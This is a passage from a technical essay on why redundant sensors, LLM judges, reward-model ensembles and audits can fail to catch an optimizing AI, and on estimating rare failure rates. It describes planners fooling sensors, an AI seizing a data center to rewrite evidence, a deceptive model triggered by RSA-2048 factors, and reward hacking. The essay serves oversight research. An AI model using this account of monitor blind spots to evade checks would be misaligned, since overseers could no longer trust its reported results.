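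The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't rank the defenses exactly. Retraining did make some attacks much harder. One new attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round version. It won 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when that version examined 4,096.

Most of the successful attackers still captured a ring, though its size and the stones inside it varied. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defense against one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A low failure rate on known exploits is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand a new search, even one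 that finds a variation on the same exploit.

Training attackers and defenders together has had more success with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model learned to attack a varied group of defenders while they learned to resist, and the defenders' performance on separate tests improved almost steadily. The variety may have helped, since Tseng and colleagues list too little diversity in training among the main weaknesses of their Go defenses. But those defenses also worked against the attacks used in training, and failed when someone trained a new attacker against the finished program. Separate tests are less demanding unless they include such an attacker.

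### Sensors that a planner can't fool by accident

In the Alignment Research Center's essay on the Fermat test, Paul Christiano similarly distinguishes hardening sensors against random actions from the much harder task of hardening them against a powerful AI system. The second task is harder because useful planners don't act at random. Suppose one random action sequence in 10³⁰ fools the vault's sensors, and one in 10²⁵ is coherent enough for a planner to propose. If every sequence that fools the sensors is coherent, and the planner is equally likely to propose any coherent sequence, then one in 100,000 of its proposals will fool them, even though it isn't trying to.

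Christiano suggests hardening the sensors until even competent plans don't fool them unless the planner is specifically trying to. He also suggests showing that a planner trying to fool them must be able to distinguish tampering from doing the task, even if the model that predicts the readings can't. One could then look for that distinction inside the planner.

He considers the second part the main obstacle. If a predictor can foresee a pass without distinguishing its possible causes, the part of the system that proposes plans may also be able to find plans that pass without distinguishing those causes. He doesn't think this necessarily follows, and he notes that the prime number example is hard to adapt to show it happening. This may be because the usual methods for constructing large Carmichael numbers start by choosing the prime factors, so anyone using them already knows the result isn't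 prime.

Adversarial images partly support his doubt. A gradient search can make a classifier report a diamond even though the search doesn't represent whether a diamond is there. But that search exploits a mistake in the classifier, whereas the vault's predictor is right about what the cameras will show. It remains unclear whether a planner could reliably fool the cameras without representing whether the diamond is there.

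A more ambitious approach is to make tampering harder than the task itself by using many different sensors and having teams try to defeat those sensors. Christiano worries that the most capable systems would still be inclined to tamper, and that only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. The approach also depends on what the predictor treats as a reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a data center's records, a system that took control of the data center could rewrite all the evidence.

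Any sensor is also vulnerable to a simple plan, which is to build another agent to fool it. A planner might propose this without working out how to fool the sensor, so hardening sensors can't reduce the probability of accidental tampering to zero. Christiano replies that the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately. If deliberate tampering always leaves a detectable distinction inside the system that plans it, the same detection method might work on the new agent.

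## Whether adding sensors makes false agreement less likely

If a planner might fool one sensor, the obvious remedy is to add more. If five sensors each falsely report success in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all five do so together in only one case in 10¹⁵.

Now suppose a common cause, such as a fault in the computer that records every reading, makes all five wrong at once with a probability of 10⁻⁷. False agreement becomes about 100 million times as common, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. If the common cause has probability k, and each of N sensors otherwise errs independently with probability p, the probability of false agreement is

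k + (1 − k)pᴺ.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for the probability that language models all answer a question wrongly. If the sensors have different error rates, the product of those rates replaces pᴺ.

| Sensors | False agreement with independent errors | With a common cause of probability 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
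| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

The fourth sensor removes about 1% of the remaining false agreement, and the fifth removes almost none. An extra sensor can also increase the share of passes that are false, because real sensors miss some successes. If the fifth sensor rejects 10% of the plans that protect the diamond, it raises the ratio of false to true passes by about 11%.

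Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the common cause, because it raises the correlation between any two sensors' errors to only about 0.0001, and a million audited cases would have only a 10% chance of including it. But a search for agreement can find it. Best-of-n with n at one million can raise the probability of the common cause to 9.5%, compared with at most one in a billion for five independent errors.

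A guided search that gets partial credit for each sensor it fools can fool all of them in far fewer attempts than the product rule predicts, even if their errors have no common cause. If a different part of the plan affects each sensor, and each takes about 1,000 attempts to fool, then fooling five sensors takes about 5,000 attempts instead of 10¹⁵, and a sixth adds only about 1,000 more.

### Multiplying many small probabilities

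Multiplying probabilities is tempting because it gives an estimate for events too rare to observe in a sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an AI system's action as catastrophic if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large in one case in 100, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ that the detector flags an action.

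That figure is far too low if a single cause can make all 20 quantities large. If such a cause has a probability of one in a million, the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴. With 30 quantities, the estimate would be 10⁻⁶⁰, but the common cause would be as likely as before, so the factor would be 10⁵⁴. The error grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

A deceptive system could easily have this structure. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi recalls Paul Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, and then attempts a coup. Suppose the system first runs N consistency checks to make sure nobody is deceiving it. Each check rarely succeeds, so multiplying their success rates makes a coup look impossible. But if someone has factored the number, all the checks succeed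 together.

Multiplication can also give too high a figure. For example, a model might write fake weapon instructions for a novel and accurate instructions on other subjects, but never accurate instructions for a weapon.

Matolcsi, who used to work at the center, also describes a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. Finding no prompt with all three in the sample doesn't show that they are independent, because a combination with a true rate of one in 10,000 would be absent from 37% of such samples.

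According to Matolcsi, the center thinks an estimator should detect any correlation the model has learned but needn't detect others. He finds this reasonable but doubts that such estimates could predict how often a model will misbehave in use, because the correlation is in the prompts people write and may not be in the model. Similarly, two sensors with no parts in common can fail in the same power cut, and inspecting their designs wouldn't show how often the power fails.

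The Alignment Research Center points out that a rough estimate may be enough to catch a deceptive system, because a system that sometimes decides to do harm would cause it far more often than a harmless system would by accident. The center's proposed estimators also look for roughly independent features inside a network before multiplying probabilities. Neither point justifies multiplying the error rates of whole sensors without evidence that the errors are independent.

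Such evidence is hard to get when the rates are very low. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the rates that life-critical software requires. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to rely on.

### Programs that different people wrote

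In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, well-tested program.

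Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. The ratio of actual to expected failures was much larger for three or more programs, which would have failed together on fewer than one test but did so on 704.

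Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults first and leave the common ones.

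*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

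Redundancy was still useful, because a majority vote can remove a fault that only one program has. When Ron and colleagues simulated votes for every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while no group of three failed more than 419. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and in each of the three programming languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 tests.

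### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, or several models as a panel of judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For another 349 models and a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even if they came from different developers.

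In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favor models whose mistakes are similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

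This can make a panel no better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, so about 9% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

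Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. A standard formula for N judges whose errors have an average correlation r is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which gives about 2.2 for N = 9 and r = 0.39. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more sensors fail together. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong together an eighth of the time, a quarter of the time or never. It would be a quarter if there were four equally likely cases: all three sensors are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is.

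Chen found such a gap in real models. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Question format also mattered. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed the same ten.

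Models may all be wrong and still give different answers, so these joint failures aren't necessarily false agreement. But if each sensor only reports whether a plan succeeded, the sensors that are wrong about a bad plan all give the same report, that it succeeded.

For two such sensors with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of r, the probability of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

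Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

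Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement in that study because individual errors were common. Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. If two sensors each err once in 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes false agreement about 100 times as common as it would be if the errors were independent.

### Optimizing against several models at once

The experiments so far measured shared errors on ordinary inputs, but a planner can search for inputs that cause them. Szegedy and colleagues found that many images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker without access to a sensor can therefore fool it by practicing on a similar one. Using different types of sensor doesn't rule out joint failures. Researchers have built objects that fool a vehicle's cameras and its lidar (a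 laser-based distance sensor) at the same time.

For reward models, the usual form of redundancy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five. In some, the models differed only in the random choices made during their final training on human preferences. In others, they also had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

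Ensembles chose better answers than single reward models, particularly when their members were pretrained separately. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by separately pretrained ensembles above the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

All the reward models in the ensemble still had some errors in common. After a language model was trained against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. In another task, summaries became twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagreed, but this can't discourage a flaw that all of them reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly gives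 a theoretical guarantee for ensembles whose errors cancel out on average, but none for errors that the members share.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Its reward depended on the probability an evaluator gave that its answer was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose above 90%, then collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be right.

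They then used four evaluators from different model families and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities, so one confident rejection could greatly lower the reward. The reward became less erratic, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The model had learned kinds of argument that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

### When extra sensors help

Extra sensors are most useful when fooling one doesn't help fool the next. A picture of a diamond might fool any number of cameras, but it won't put the right weight on a weight sensor. A planner would need a second trick for the weight sensor, unless it could tamper with something both kinds of sensor depend on, such as the recording computer. Using sensors that work on different physical principles therefore removes some shared causes of error but leaves others.

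Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware engineers don't assume that duplication will prevent such shared failures, so they look for them and change the design to remove them or make them less likely.

Redundancy also helps when the system can respond safely to a disagreement. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. The crew could then land the aircraft with backup procedures. This protects against any fault that affects only one of the programs, even if nobody knows which one is right.

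A held-out sensor, which the planner neither optimizes for nor observes, protects differently. Suppose it accepts all true passes and only 10% of false ones. Rejecting every plan that fails it cuts the ratio of false to true passes to a tenth. But if no plan can protect the diamond and the planner may keep trying after each rejection, it will get a false pass accepted in about ten attempts on average. A planner that learns about the sensor from these rejections may soon need fewer attempts. The owner can slow this down by limiting attempts, keeping the reason for a rejection secret, or changing the held-out sensor.

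Random audits work best against repeated false passes. If an owner audits 1% of passes at random and the audit is reliable, a planner that produces 1,000 false passes has only about a 0.004% chance of avoiding detection. A single false pass escapes 99% of the time, so audits offer little protection if one theft is enough. A planner that responds to penalties may still avoid cheating, but at a 1% audit rate the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain from an undetected false pass.

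Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy stayed stable when they showed the evaluator the correct answer to 10% of the problems during training, and declined only slightly when they showed it 1%. They tested only a small model on one type of problem. That model also couldn't tell which problems the evaluator had correct answers for, but a more capable system might be able to.

### Estimating the rate of false agreement

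To estimate the rate of false agreement, we can list everything that could make several sensors wrong together, such as shared power, software, training data or storage. We then multiply each cause's probability by the error rates of the sensors it doesn't affect, and add the results. For example, if a fake diamond appears in front of both vault cameras in one case in 100,000, and the weight plate independently errs in one case in 1,000, they produce one false agreement in 100 million cases. If the recording computer reports a diamond by mistake in one case in 10 million, it produces ten times as many false agreements, because it affects all three readings. The list will probably be incomplete, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

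The next step is to estimate from audited errors how strongly the sensors' errors are correlated. Suppose each camera errs once in 1,000 cases, and audits have found 200 cases in which the first wrongly showed a diamond. If the second camera was also wrong in 60 of them, the two fail together about three times in 10,000 cases, instead of once in a million as they would if their errors were independent. If the plate was right in all 60, its error rate in such cases is probably below 5%. All three sensors would then agree falsely in at most about 1.5 cases in 100,000. The product rule would have given one in a billion, but 60 joint errors are too few to support a figure that low.

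These audits have to include cases in which all the sensors agree. An owner who audits only disagreements will find many errors but no false agreements. If the sensors are language models, a method from Gorbett and colleagues gives a lower limit on the rate of shared errors without any audits. It presents two models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a result of zero doesn't mean the models share no errors.

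Finally, the owner needs to repeat the estimate on optimized plans. Plans from a search that used all three sensors have already passed all three, so they can't show how often one sensor would have caught a plan that fooled the others. To measure this, the owner can have the planner optimize for the two cameras alone, then audit the results until they find 200 false passes. If the plate is also wrong in 30 of them, its error rate on these plans is 15%, compared with 0.1% on ordinary nights. The owner can then repeat the test, leaving out each camera in turn. Even these rates may be too low, because a planner that also optimized for the remaining sensor would probably fool it more often. The owner therefore also needs to audit a random sample of the passes from a search that used all three.

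## Estimating probabilities too small to observe by sampling

An auditor who checks 10,000 random plans and finds no false passes has not shown that false passes never happen. If their true rate is p, the probability of finding none among n independent plans is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With no errors in n plans, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about

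3/n.

For 10,000 plans, this bound is 0.03%. Showing that a rate is below one in a billion would take three billion plans without an error. If one error occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n.

The true rate may be far below the bound. Measuring it to within 10% by plain sampling requires about 100 errors, because the relative uncertainty of a count is one over its square root. At an error rate of one in a billion, finding 100 errors takes about 10¹¹ plans, or about three years at a thousand plans per second.

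Several methods can estimate such rates with far fewer samples. They assume a fixed, known distribution, such as the natural distribution of plans. An optimizer changes that distribution, so estimating the error rate under optimization requires another step.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a second distribution, R, in which errors are more common, and then corrects for the change. If an outcome is 1,000 times as probable under R as under the natural distribution P, each appearance of it counts as one thousandth. With n draws from R, the estimate is

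P(E) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(x)/R(x), summed over the draws x that are errors.

The ratio P(x)/R(x) is called the weight of x. On average, the formula gives exactly the right answer if R can produce every error that P can.

For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 6 with probability about 10⁻⁹. We can draw instead from a normal distribution with the same spread but centered on 6, so that half of the draws exceed 6. The weight of a draw x is exp(18 − 6x), so a draw of exactly 6 counts as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a draw of 7 as 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹. About 700 draws give an accuracy of 10%, whereas plain sampling needs 10¹¹.

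Making errors too common increases the number of draws we need. If we center the distribution on 8, 98% of the draws exceed 6, but we need about 4,900 draws for the same accuracy. Under the original distribution, most of the probability above 6 lies just above 6, where the new distribution produces few draws. Those few have very large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on how many there happen to be.

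Ideally, R would be P restricted to the errors. Every weight would then equal P(E), and a single draw would give the exact answer. We can't construct this distribution without already knowing P(E), but a good R approximates it by making errors common while keeping their relative frequencies close to their relative frequencies under P.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling works best if we know roughly where the errors are. Multilevel splitting can find them in stages, but it needs a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to being an error. It treats a one-in-a-billion event as nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before:

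P(x > 6) ≈ P(x > 1.28) × P(x > 2.33 | x > 1.28) × … × P(x > 6 | x > 5.61).

We might start with 1,000 ordinary draws, set the first threshold at the value that the highest 100 exceed, and make ten copies of each of those 100. We then move every copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. An acceptance rule for the other steps keeps the copies distributed like ordinary draws above the threshold. We set the next threshold at the value that a tenth of the moved copies exceed, and repeat the procedure until we reach the event.

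If the random steps made the copies fully independent, 8,100 draws at each stage, or about 73,000 in all, would give an accuracy of 10%. In practice, copies stay similar to their originals for a while, so each needs many steps. This method takes more computation than the 700 draws of importance sampling, but it doesn't require knowing in advance where the errors are.

The planner in the two-room task also kept the best tenth of its plans in each round. But it did nothing to preserve the natural proportions of the surviving plans, so we can't get a probability just by multiplying the fractions it kept.

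### Estimates that don't require an example

Both methods have to find errors before they can count them, which may be impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate. It is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, because the hash behaves like a random number.

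Activation extrapolation applies this idea to neural networks. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The method fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the error.

The simplest version that Wu and Hilton tested estimates the probability that a language model will choose a particular target token next. The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and chooses the token with the highest one. Wu and Hilton measured how far the target token's logit fell below the highest logit on ordinary inputs. They then fitted a normal distribution to these gaps and used it to estimate the probability that the gap is zero.

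Their other version splits each vector of final activations into a part along a direction that matters for the target token and a part containing everything else. If the two parts are independent, any first part could have occurred with any second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. One then counts the combinations that would produce the target token. Some may do so even if none of the original inputs did.

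Recombining helps more when the two parts contribute more evenly to the event. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, about 30,000 inputs are enough to find a combination that produces it if the contributions are equal and normally distributed. If one part matters twice as much as the other, it takes about 100,000 inputs. If only one part matters, it takes about a billion, because recombining doesn't help.

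Mechanistic estimation calculates the probability from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. In the simplest case, a neuron adds up 100 independent standard normal inputs, each multiplied by 0.1. The total is also standard normal, so we can calculate that it exceeds 6 about once in a billion times.

### Tests with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested two forms of importance sampling and both forms of activation extrapolation on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate the probability that a model would output one particular token next. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, Spanish text fragments and hexadecimal characters, with every token drawn independently.

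To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

One form of importance sampling raised the probability of each input token separately, according to its average effect on the target's logit. The other took a random walk through whole inputs and favored those that gave the target a high logit, so it could also find tokens that raised the logit only when they appeared together. The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors, which were measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong.

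| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation from a normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation from recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than recombining activations, but even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 on the largest model. Recombining activations improved with a larger budget but leveled off before matching importance sampling, because it relies on a false assumption of independence that more samples can't correct.

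These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone who needed the estimate wouldn't have. Among other things, the formula replaced every estimate of zero with a small positive number.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared unadjusted estimates on the same models and distributions. Importance sampling often found no successful input for the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

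Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting to activations. They fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a normal one to the final activations, drew samples from it, and moved them toward the region where the target token scores highest. Because activations are continuous, the samples can move in small steps, which is difficult with text.

The best method depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates. In the loss that Wu and Hilton mainly used, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Under that loss, recombining activations beat splitting because most of its errors were overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining for the two-layer model. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average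 but varied more from token to token.

Splitting activations estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, which may have the wrong tail, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu traced several severe underestimates to the fitted tail. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even the "true" values have a relative standard error of 48%, because the event occurs in only about four of 4.3 billion inputs. All of this evidence comes from tiny models, random strings of tokens and events that consist of a single token.

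### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

A model can also fail on rare occasions when given the same prompt repeatedly, because it generates text partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always output the most probable next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

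Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an altered copy of the model to estimate the rates from fewer responses. They altered the copy by activation steering, which takes the average difference in activations between two sets of examples, such as safe and unsafe ones, and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations as it writes. A strongly steered model produces more harmful responses, but they may be unlike the original model's. The researchers therefore mixed the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after a certain number of tokens, and searched for settings that kept the estimate stable.

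The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. But the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, so it provides little evidence about lower rates. One published estimate, for a request to the model Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by plain sampling. The best paraphrase of that request had an estimated rate of 0.15%, which is high enough to check that way.

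*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a random walk through whole texts. At each step, the researchers cut a text at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favored the rare property. They ran the walk several times, varying how strongly the rule favored the property, and combined the samples to reconstruct the model's normal distribution of texts. In its basic form, the method needs only the model's texts, so it could work without access to the weights.

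Dorman and colleagues applied this method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often its stories are very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens as plain sampling, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Some of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave such texts surprisingly high probabilities. When the researchers doubled the length of the walk, a few estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their full value. They think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

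*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested Dorman's method on events whose probabilities are known more precisely. Dorman's method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. The paper's own method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and uses this copy for importance sampling.

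Training the copy is difficult because a text's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If the copy makes every token in a 50-token text 10% more probable, the whole text becomes 117 times as probable. Small changes can therefore produce very uneven weights. Iterative Unalignment repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy to raise a substitute score that gives partial credit, such as the average log probability of a target word at every position.
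3. Subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the original model, calculated over all possible next tokens at each position.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the weights are too uneven, or relax it if they are even.

In the main tests, Yang and colleagues ran 300 rounds, then drew new texts from the finished copy and weighted them as usual. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were a particular token appearing somewhere in the model's text.

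They could obtain reliable reference probabilities for these events without seeing them happen. At each position, the original model assigns the target token some probability, even if it then samples another token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from each text. For the rarest events in 50-token texts, the resulting uncertainty was below 1%. The same method works for other errors if the last random step has a known probability.

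Yang and colleagues measured how many samples a method needed to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. For an event of probability p, plain sampling needs about 3/p samples, because with fewer its estimate is zero more than 5% of the time. For 50-token texts and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain sampling needed about 92 million samples on average, and Iterative Unalignment needed 1,103. Including the training of the copy reduced the gain from about 84,000-fold to 949-fold. The gain stayed above 800-fold for shorter texts and for stricter accuracy targets, the strictest of which was a factor of about three.

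The gains were smaller for events that required three words in any order. The rarest of these had a probability of about four in a million, and the gain was 11-fold after accounting for the computation used in training. For the most common, at 0.7%, the method needed about 150 times as much computation as plain sampling.

All these events had convenient substitute scores, and none was a realistic failure by an agent. For a failure such as deleting important data, someone would have to find a substitute score that covers every important way it can happen. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. Their early experiments suggest that the method still works when the substitute is somewhat too broad, though it becomes less accurate as the mismatch grows. If the substitute leaves out some ways the event can happen, the penalty can't restore them.

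### Calculating the average from the weights

The Alignment Research Center has taken mechanistic estimation furthest for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a particular multilayer perceptron's average output over normally distributed inputs from its weights. Each layer of a multilayer perceptron computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum.

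The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. A weighted sum changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way, but the effect of the function then applied to each sum is harder to calculate. A common function replaces negative values with zero. Applied to a standard normal variable, it gives a variable that is no longer normal, with an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The method approximates such effects with a series and passes the resulting cumulants to the next layer. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

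For networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, plain sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions, and the result is an average over random networks. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. For probabilities in the tails of the output, its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

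Networks with random weights are an unusually easy case because their activations are nearly independent and close to normal. Training creates structure that could make these approximations fail. Wu and colleagues did use the method to train one network to imitate another, but the imitated network had random weights. So these results don't show that the method would work on a trained language model or a planner. The error also grows with the number of layers, and Wu and colleagues can't yet analyze precisely how.

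### Why an estimate can be badly wrong

Importance sampling can give a stable estimate that leaves out the most common kind of error. Suppose that a standard normal value counts as an error if it is either above 6 or below −5. Errors below −5 are about 290 times as common as errors above 6. Someone who knows only about the errors above 6 and draws 700 values around 6 will almost certainly see none below −5. The estimate will be about 290 times too low, and repeating the procedure will give nearly the same number.

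The formula is still correct on average because a value of −5 would have a weight of about 7 × 10²⁰, but no sample of practical size will contain one. The usual diagnostic, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, doesn't detect this problem because it uses only the errors that were drawn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure.

Researchers can check the sampling distribution by calculating the weight of an error found another way, such as by manual testing or a different search. If that weight is far larger than those in the sample, the distribution undersamples errors of that kind. Drawing part of the sample around each known kind of error corrects this for those kinds, but not for kinds that nobody has found.

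An estimate of zero is also easy to misread. With plain sampling, finding no errors in n draws gives an upper bound of 3/n on the error rate. With importance sampling, that bound applies to the altered distribution and may not hold for the natural one, where the missing errors may be far more common. Taking half of the draws from the natural distribution limits every weight to 2, so finding no errors gives a bound of 6/n. The natural half alone would give the same bound, so the other half adds nothing unless it finds an error.

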